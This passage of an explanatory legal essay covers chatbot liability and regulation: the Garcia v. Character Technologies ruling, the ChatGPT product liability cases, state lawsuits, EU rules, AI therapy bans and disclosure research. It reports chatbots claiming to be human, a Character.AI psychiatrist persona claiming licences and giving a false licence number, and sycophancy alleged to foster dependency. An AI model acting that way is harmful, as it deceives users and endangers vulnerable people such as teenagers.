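The legal claims a victim can bring depend partly on whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech. If it is a product, the victim can rely on strict liability. If it is a service, the victim normally has to prove negligence or a breach of contract. If the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its replies as speech, the company may have a defence against both strict liability and negligence claims, because a court that awards damages for speech is restricting it.

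The labels can overlap. An app might count as a product when it admits a 12-year-old without an age check, while its replies count as speech. American courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a comment from the University of Minnesota's law school. The first prominent case to test that view on a humanlike chatbot came in Florida.

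### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and grew withdrawn. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character he had written about.

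Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of it (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). Like the judge in Derek Mobley's case, she assumed in deciding this that the allegations were true, so she made no finding on whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

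Much of the complaint concerned humanlike design. Garcia alleged that the company had built its characters to resemble other people on a messaging app. They stuttered to convey nervousness and wrote "Uhm" and "Heh". Three dots appeared beside a character's name, as if someone were typing. Many characters insisted that they were real people when users asked. The company had marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive", according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*.

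The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, which does not define "product" but gives cars, water heaters and chairs as examples. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat ideas as products, including one that rejected a strict liability claim over the words and pictures in the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. That complaint concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed.

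Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design, alleging that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

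This classed the human mannerisms as design, although a character's "Uhm" is also a word in a message. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling. More precisely, Conway answered it for the purpose of letting the claims go ahead, and neither a jury nor a higher court ever reviewed her answer.

The humanlike design also kept Google in the case. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial role in building it into a defective product. Garcia alleged that the app's language model had originated at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Conway identified the alleged defect as the model's "anthropomorphic nature", which led Sewell to read too much into its words.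 On this theory, a company that supplies a humanlike model could be liable to users it never deals with.

Google's caution also counted against it. In 2021 it declined to release an earlier chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on, and its employees warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Conway accepted such warnings as support for a plausible claim that Google knew the later app was defective, so a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing also survived. A developer that studies how readily people see a mind in its system may therefore create evidence for a future plaintiff, though ignoring the subject would not look careful either.

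Garcia also claimed that the company had deceived users into believing that the characters were real people and that some were licensed therapists. Florida's consumer protection statute requires a deceptive or unfair practice that actually harmed the plaintiff, so she had to allege that Sewell had been misled. Conway found that she had alleged he was misled into believing the characters were real, but had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because "anthropomorphic design decisions" had allegedly harmed him.

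For this claim, the plaintiff had to prove how the user perceived the chatbot, so it is a poor fit for many people who become attached to chatbots. A user who knows that a companion is a machine, and loves it anyway, may be harmed without having been deceived. Garcia argued that a child of Sewell's age lacked the maturity to understand that the character was not real, but that would be harder to argue for an adult.

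Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, holding that any outrageous conduct had been directed at Sewell and not at his mother, who was not present. She added that Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, which a chatbot on a phone cannot make.

In January 2026, news broke that the defendants were likely to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). *Garcia* then settled before the court reached the merits.

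### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on their users' right to receive speech rather than their own right to speak. Conway let them raise it, comparing them to a beer seller who in 1976 had successfully challenged a ban on sales to young men on those customers' behalf. But the defendants still had to show that the output was speech, and she wrote that they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them alike.

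Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett thought an algorithm expresses its owner's choice when it carries out the owner's decision to exclude a message. She doubted whether the same holds when the owner leaves the decision to an AI system, since perhaps no human has chosen to express anything. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second case, and was "not prepared" to hold that its output was speech "at this stage".

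She wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. She cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a case about a talking cat whose owners objected to paying for a business licence. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the footnote a strawman in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody had claimed that the chatbot had rights. He is correct that the footnote decided nothing. The defendants were companies, which have First Amendment rights, and users may have a right to read a chatbot's text even if the chatbot has no rights.

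Goldman mainly objects that design and content cannot be separated. He argues that designing an app is itself expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app conveys. He also thinks strings of words are obviously speech, so the only real question is who is speaking. The free speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis of these issues cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Calvert, who also believes the First Amendment protects chatbot output, explains that if it does, most injury claims, including those for negligence, would fail unless plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

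Garcia's lawyers replied that speech requires an intention to express something, which a language model lacks. Conway agreed with the defendants that the legal test Garcia's lawyers had borrowed was designed for conduct, such as burning a flag, not words. But she held that even pure speech must be expressive, which left the question of intention open. Chatbots also differ in practice from older media such as films and rulebooks, whose makers approve them before everyone receives the same version. Nobody at Character Technologies read a character's messages to Sewell before he received them.

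One way to test whether an alleged defect lies in design or content is to ask what the company would have to change to fix it. Adding an age check or a reporting button would not change what the chatbot says, and shortening its memory or removing the typing dots probably would not either. But stopping it from professing love or claiming to be human would, so a court that awarded damages for those statements would be penalising words. Goldman's objection is therefore weak against some of Garcia's allegations but strong against those about the behaviour that makes a chatbot seem most like a person.

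The argument about intention is also awkward for both sides. To prove a design defect, plaintiffs want to show that the company deliberately made its chatbot humanlike, but on Barrett's reasoning, a deliberate human choice is what makes an output expressive. The company wants to present the chatbot's manner as its own creative work when it argues about speech, but as an unpredictable product of training when it argues about blame. *Garcia* ended before anyone had to resolve these conflicts.

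Goldman also argued in May 2025 that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring them online "until we hear otherwise". The next month the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The ruling weakens his argument, but it concerned sexual material and so leaves open whether a state could require age checks for every companion app.

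### What the ChatGPT plaintiffs call defects

Lawyers have since brought the same theory against OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant rather than an app for talking to fictional characters. In a San Francisco Superior Court order of 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve California lawsuits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal arguments, but it does not decide who is right.

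The first eight cases all concern GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used, and harms in or after April 2025. Five are about deaths, of people between 16 and 48, and the others about delusions and similar injuries. The plaintiffs claim strict liability, negligence and unfair business practices. In their memorandum asking for coordination, they allege that several features fostered psychological dependency:

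- a persistent memory that stored intimate personal details;
- "anthropomorphic mannerisms" designed to convey humanlike empathy;
- heightened sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot mirrored and affirmed users' emotions;
- a tendency to press for further exchanges; and
- availability at all hours, which could displace human relationships.

Only the second item is humanlike in the narrow sense. No friend is available at all hours, and few are constantly agreeable. The plaintiffs argue that the features work together, because a chatbot that remembers a user's troubles and responds with apparent sympathy can take the place of a friend or therapist. If the test is what the company would have to change, the memory and constant availability look like product features, while the sympathy and flattery consist of words.

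The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, also argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Humanlike design might affect this test, because someone who experiences a chatbot as a caring confidant may expect it to respond to talk of suicide as a caring person would. A jury might find that expectation reasonable if the company encouraged it. No court has yet decided this question.

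In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that Adam had described years of suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines could reply that the repeated referrals show the system had detected the danger but continued the conversation. But OpenAI could dispute causation whichever category the court chose, because strict liability also requires proof that the defect caused the harm.

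OpenAI has also disputed the product label in three lawsuits in a Florida federal court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all three suits. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that no one is liable when a user commits a crime with accurate facts supplied by a chatbot, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The widow had already argued that the First Amendment could not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

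Conway's ruling does not bind the judge in these cases, and a judge who followed it could still rule for OpenAI, because a complaint that a chatbot supplied dangerous facts is about ideas unless the plaintiffs can tie the harm to a missing safeguard. They might argue that a well-designed system would have detected the gunman's plan, but OpenAI has argued that it could not have known about it.

The Californian plaintiffs face a less favourable precedent than *Garcia*. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a coordinated proceeding over social media addiction, the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that one plaintiff won even without product liability, when a jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young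 users.

In 2023 a federal court in the same state took a different view of much the same technology, holding that some functions of social media platforms resembled tangible products closely enough to support a product liability claim. The disagreement could recur with ChatGPT, because one lawsuit against OpenAI is in federal court. In that case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A separate state case claims that it contributed to his killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the estate's case until the state cases finish, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Two courts in San Francisco may therefore classify the same chatbot differently until California's Supreme Court decides what counts as a product under state law.

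The two Soelberg cases also differ over comparative fault, because the user is the victim only in the case brought by Soelberg's estate. If Adams had nothing to do with the conversations, her family would not lose compensation because of any fault of hers. Jurors could still place much of the blame on her son, who killed her, and so reduce what OpenAI pays.

The March verdict suggests that the product label matters less than one would expect from the legal dispute over it. Plaintiffs with good evidence that a company ignored known risks can win in negligence. The label matters most when a company took reasonable care and its chatbot still hurt somebody, or when the victim cannot get proof of carelessness. A ruling that a chatbot's replies are protected speech could hurt plaintiffs far more, since it would threaten both negligence and product liability claims.

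Courts are also avoiding the general question of whether software is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) observes that they now ask whether particular features work like the components, warnings or safeguards that product liability law already covers. This lets plaintiffs proceed without winning the wider argument. Even a company that eventually wins may first have to hand over internal tests and design documents. Defendants also have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE points out, so uncertainty about how a chatbot will be classified gives companies a reason to settle.

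### The attorneys general's route

State governments can avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a product by suing for deception. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The eight complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, but the states filed them separately, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider similar claims (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

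The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions, as well as the company's suggested minimum ages for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. A second group of claims concerns the collection of children's data.

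The states cite the models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. They allege that the company falsely assured users of safety, and the imitation of emotion helps to show why the assurance was false. Unlike the deception claim in *Garcia*, this claim does not depend on users mistaking ChatGPT for a human being.

This route also has a First Amendment advantage. The Constitution gives little or no protection to false statements a company makes to sell its product, so the states can challenge OpenAI's advertising without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are speech. They would lose some of that advantage if they asked a court to penalise the emotional language itself. Goldman raised this difficulty in *Garcia*, arguing that a character's insistence on being real was editorial content, not marketing.

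The main drawback for injured users is that the states bring these lawsuits. A state can seek penalties and a court order that changes how the company behaves, but a grieving family would normally need its own claim to recover its losses.

### Legislative answers

Legislators could settle the classification by statute. In September 2025 Garcia testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, objecting in her written testimony to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Later that month committee members Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. An operator could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified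 or deliberately misused a system.

Congress has not passed the bill. It would settle whether software is tangible enough to be a product, and a developer could no longer avoid product liability by calling its chatbot a service. But a statute cannot override the First Amendment, so even if every chatbot were a product by law, courts would still have to decide whether a humanlike manner is a design feature or a form of expression.

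The European Union has gone further by explicitly including software in its new Product Liability Directive, which was adopted in 2024 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive applies whether the software is on a device or runs in the cloud, so a company cannot avoid strict liability by offering a chatbot as an online subscription. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

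Several of the directive's rules suit claims about companion apps. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers how the company presented it, how people would foreseeably use it and the specific needs of its intended users. A lawyer could cite a persona that invites lonely teenagers to confide in it as evidence on each of these factors.

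The directive also deals with opaque systems. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the victim shows that what is presumed is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

Even so, the European rules preserve a version of the American distinction. Under the directive's preamble, information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already applied a similar rule under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong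 advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the advice was information, like the newspaper's. The user could answer that the software generated the advice, and that software which produces dangerous instructions is defective, as a faulty navigation system is. The second argument seems stronger, because the new directive treats an AI system as a product and generating text is what a chatbot is for, but the question will remain open until the Court of Justice rules. European plaintiffs may find it easier to bring claims over humanlike features than over bad advice, since a persona that fosters dependency is hard to describe as mere information.

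The directive leaves out many kinds of loss. It would not cover Jake Moffatt's airfare, which was a purely financial loss, or the business records that the AI system deleted in the mock trial, because lost data qualify only if nobody used them for professional purposes. It also excludes discrimination, so a European in Derek Mobley's position would have to rely on other laws.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans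 injured by a chatbot can therefore use the new strict liability rules, but those who lose only money because of a chatbot's false statement depend on national contract and negligence law.

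## Rules against passing as a human or a professional

Liability law deals mostly with harm that has already happened, but a company can break laws on what an AI system may claim to be before anyone is harmed. Some of these laws require companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Others bar companies from presenting a chatbot as a doctor or therapist, and a few forbid them to offer therapy by chatbot at all.

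### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

California passed one of the earliest disclosure laws in 2018, when legislators were worried mainly about automated accounts on social media. The law forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, with the intent to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. Intent is hard to prove, and because the deception must also concern the content of the message, a shop whose chatbot passes for human but describes the goods accurately has probably not broken this law.

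In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer asks. Since a 2025 amendment, the request must be a clear and unambiguous attempt to find out whether the other party is a human or an AI. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose their use of AI without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, for example when a system collects health information and gives advice on which a patient might base an important decision. A business is safe from enforcement if it discloses its use of AI at the start of a conversation and throughout.

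The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing that they are dealing with a human being, unless a clear and conspicuous notice tells them otherwise. The rule applies whether or not the company intends to deceive and whether or not the customer asks if they are dealing with a human. The law firm Verrill (2025) notes that businesses must judge for themselves when a notice is necessary, and that the rule appears to cover phone systems as well as websites. Humanlike design matters under this rule because a human name, a photograph or a natural voice makes customers more likely to mistake the system for a person.

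The European Union starts from the opposite presumption. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, the provider (usually the developer) of a system that interacts directly with people must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed parts of Article 50, but the law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the delay concerns Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content so that other software can detect it.

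The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the exception should apply only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, but a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to the public and its nature would be less obvious to some users, such as children.

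Under the guidelines, a human profile picture and a human-sounding voice make it less obvious that a chatbot is an AI. This makes little difference for most consumer chatbots, because even a plain text box open to everyone needs a notice. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice could be more lenient about a chatbot that everybody recognises.

The Commission also says that a greeting or label stating that the user is interacting with an AI system would be enough notice, but a line in the terms and conditions, calling the system an "assistant", or mentioning that it uses a large language model would not. One prominent notice before the first exchange usually suffices, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users may form attachments, as with AI companions. (Some American companion chatbot laws and China's rules also require repeated notices.) The system must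 disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks or the conversation suggests that the user is confused. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates must also disclose whom it is acting for.

A single conversation can fall under some of these rules and outside others. Suppose a mattress company sells to customers in all four places, and its website has a chatbot called Maya, shown with a photograph of a smiling woman. Nothing on the website discloses that Maya is a chatbot. A customer writes that her back hurts and asks what Maya would choose. Maya replies, "The firm one. I switched last year and I sleep so much better." When the customer asks if Maya is a real person, the chatbot answers, "I'm on the sales team here!"

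| Rule | Before the customer asks | After she asks |
|---|---|---|
| California | Breach only if the company meant to deceive her about the mattress | The same |
| Utah | No duty to disclose | Breach |
| Maine | Breach if a reasonable consumer might take Maya for a human | The same, with stronger evidence |
| EU | Breach from the first message | A further breach |

In California, the outcome would depend largely on where the story about sleeping better came from. If an employee had written it into Maya's instructions, a court could infer an intent to deceive customers about the mattress. If the language model had generated it without such an instruction, the company could deny that intent. In Utah, the exact question matters. If the customer had asked only whether Maya ever woke up with a stiff back, the company would not have had to tell her that Maya was an AI, even though she clearly thought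 Maya was a person.

Which rules apply also depends on the setting. If Maya were canvassing for a political candidate, the rules in Maine and Utah would not apply, because they concern trade with consumers. California's rule could apply because it covers attempts to influence a vote, and the EU's could apply because it does not depend on the purpose of the conversation.

### The psychiatrist on Character.AI

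A notice that Maya is a machine would have satisfied all four rules. Such a notice does much less for a company whose chatbot claims to be a doctor, as a Pennsylvania lawsuit illustrates. The state's medical board sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026, and the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the evidence.

An investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that assessing whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed British medical registration and seven years of practice. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania,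 it claimed to be licensed there too and gave him an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

The board relied on the Medical Practice Act, a general licensing law that was not written for AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the Act forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine or to present themselves as authorised to practise it, so using a title or claiming a credential may break the law even if no treatment is given. The board does not have to show that anyone was injured, which makes its task easier than Megan Garcia's was in Florida, where a deception claim required actual harm.

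Character Technologies replied that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that notices in the chat tell people to treat everything as fiction. The argument has some force, since an actor who plays a doctor on television is not practising medicine, but the actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms. A person who tells Emilie about weeks of exhaustion may be playing a game or looking for help, and the company cannot easily tell which. *Character flaw* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, advises that disclaimers will not protect a company if its system claims professional credentials. Cooley adds that a disclaimer could hurt the company by suggesting that the company knew what the law required.

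Emilie was not unusual. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes an experiment by the news organisation Spotlight PA, in which a reporter tried doctor characters on companion and role-playing sites. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI produced false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances, so developers can evidently prevent such claims.

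The cases differ in how much the user contributed. Talkie already offered a character called "Dr. Jenna", which gave its licence number as 12345. Replika's chatbot first said that it could not give advice and suggested a healthcare provider, and it claimed a licence only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who assigns a chatbot the role of doctor can hardly believe that it is one, so the state's argument is much stronger against Talkie. Kindroid told White that its model invents a licence number as it would any other detail that suits the role. This is probably accurate, but a frightened user has no way of knowing it.

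Pennsylvania asked a court to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and Texas has opened an investigation into similar characters, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy generally limits the collection of money from a company but does not stop a state from enforcing its licensing laws.

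The states also sought to bind any buyer of the business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing in which a coalition of attorneys general listed conditions for any sale, including the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers and an end to misleading claims about whether characters are human. The coalition included 40 attorneys general, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They reserved the right to object to a sale, but their filing did not itself impose the conditions.

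### Laws on titles and laws on therapy

Legislators have written rules specifically for AI. Some restrict what companies may claim about a system, and others restrict the service it may provide. News coverage can blur this distinction. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but Tennessee's law does not ban therapy by chatbot.

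Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, provides that anyone who develops or deploys an AI system "shall not advertise or represent to the public" that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. LexBlog (2026) notes that the law is less than a page long but lets private individuals sue. A company could offer a chatbot that discusses depression for hours without breaking the law, as long as the company never called it a therapist.

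The law is less clear if the company's advertising is careful but the chatbot claims to be a therapist. The statute addresses what a person represents to the public, and the company might argue that a reply in a private chat is neither its own statement nor a public one. The reasoning in *Moffatt*, the Canadian case about a bereavement fare, weighs against this argument, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything its chatbot told a customer.

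California law already reserved certain titles and terms for licensed health workers. AB 489 extends those restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or in the way it functions, which would include its replies. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that the licensing board for each profession handles violations. The boards can recognize false credentials, but they usually discipline individual practitioners and have little experience investigating software companies.

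Delaware's 2026 law, as Cooley describes it, forbids a "nonhuman entity", including an agent powered by AI, to use titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse" or to practise medicine. Read literally, the law applies to the software itself, which cannot obey a law or pay a fine. A court would presumably apply it to the company that runs the software, as courts do in other cases where an object causes harm.

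Illinois went further in August 2025 by barring companies from offering AI therapy, or advertising a chatbot as a therapy tool, without the involvement of a licensed professional. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but not to make treatment decisions or communicate with clients, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. Nevada had adopted similar restrictions that June, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation (Quartz, 2026).

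Several states followed in 2026, mostly relying on their existing power to license mental health professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Maine's LD 2082, which took effect in July, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026). Colorado's law took effect in August, and Rhode Island's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Vermont's, in force since June, makes an exception for approved research studies (Digital Health Insights, 2026).

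Maine therefore has two rules, and disclosure satisfies only one of them. A chatbot that opens every conversation by stating that it is software complies with the state's 2025 disclosure law, because no reasonable consumer would take it for a human. But an operator that offers the same chatbot to the public as therapy breaks the 2026 law despite the notice.

Utah, by contrast, allows mental health chatbots if the company discloses that they are not human and protects what users tell them. The state's definition includes any chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, so a company cannot avoid the rules just by leaving the word "therapy" out of its advertising. According to Cooley, Utah has also signed an agreement for an app called ElizaChat that relaxes some legal requirements in return for safeguards.

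Whether a ban or a disclosure rule protects people better depends partly on how well the chatbots work. In a trial that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, people with depression who used a generative AI chatbot called Therabot for four weeks reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, a larger improvement than a waiting-list group reported. But clinicians monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. The result supports Vermont's exception for research more than an unsupervised app.

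Therapy laws are also weak because people confide in chatbots that are not sold as therapists. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reports that many of the laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some therapy apps blocked users in states with bans, while others changed nothing and waited for clarity. Virginia legislator Michelle Maldonado cited recent teenage suicides when she proposed a ban modelled on Illinois's, according to an article on the Ohio House of Representatives website. But those teenagers had used chatbots not meant for therapy, and a law limited to therapy might not have covered those chatbots.

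### When a chatbot is a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds another category, the medical device. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, or for affecting the body other than by chemical action. The maker of a device that poses more than a low risk normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, unless an exemption applies. Software for general wellness is exempt.

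The FDA can look beyond a maker's description of its product when deciding what the product is intended for. Cooley's list of the evidence it can consider includes the product's design and advertising, the company's statements and the circumstances of distribution. In a 1992 case about latex gloves, a federal court held that a manufacturer could not escape regulation merely by saying that it had not meant to sell the product as a device. A chatbot that offers tips for managing stress would probably count as wellness software, but one that asks about symptoms, names a disorder and recommends treatment looks much more like a device, whatever the company says in its terms of service.

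A humanlike persona could be evidence that a chatbot has a medical purpose. The description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" suggests that purpose more strongly than a blank text box does, although Character.AI could respond that a user wrote the description and that the company's own purpose was entertainment. A chatbot with no persona would still be a medical device if its developer sold it to diagnose depression.

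The FDA has so far left most of this area to the states. Cooley attributes this to timing and limited resources, not a lack of legal power. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any.

### What disclosure does to users

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people respond differently once they know what they are talking to. A notice can correct a user who mistakes an AI for a human, but people often perceive personhood in systems they know are AI. Eliza's users still felt understood after someone had explained how the program worked, and most people in the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues saw consciousness in a chatbot that had instructions not to pretend to be human.

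Disclosure changes how people treat a system they would otherwise take for human. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, using either human employees or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself as a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient employees and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and cared less, and they were curter with it.

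Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found something similar that year with a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but only when people believed the bots were human.

Both experiments predate today's chatbots, and customers who now talk to AI every day may react less strongly. The experiments still show why a company might prefer not to tell customers they are talking to AI, and why the timing of the notice matters. Article 50 requires notice by the first interaction, while Utah's rule for ordinary businesses requires it only if the customer asks.

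A notice that a reply came from an AI can also reduce the comfort people take from it. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who had described a difficult situation felt more heard after reading a reply from an AI than after reading one from a human volunteer. But people felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from an AI.

The effect on attachment is less clear, because some people confide in a machine because it is a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, an animated interviewer questioned people about their lives. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of being judged, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was operating it. Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) had people discuss their feelings with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote all the replies, and participants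 benefited about equally whichever they believed. A notice may therefore do little to discourage the most intimate conversations, and could encourage some of them.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo took this argument further in a 2026 article about mandatory reminders. They contend that users of companion chatbots generally know they are not talking to a human, so reminders are unlikely to weaken their attachment. For lonely users, a reminder may deepen their distress. They also raise the possibility that a suicidal user who longs to be with the character could take the reminder to mean that this is impossible in this world.

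That danger is plausible, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo inferred it from earlier research, not from a trial of reminders with lonely users. Reminders might still help a young child, or someone who has come to believe over weeks of conversation that a secret mind is speaking through the app. The Commission's rule for confused users seems to fit the evidence better than a notice at fixed intervals, because it requires the provider to respond when a user shows signs of having lost track of what the system is. But it is harder to enforce, since an inspector can count notices but has to judge whether a user was confused.

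### The free-speech objection

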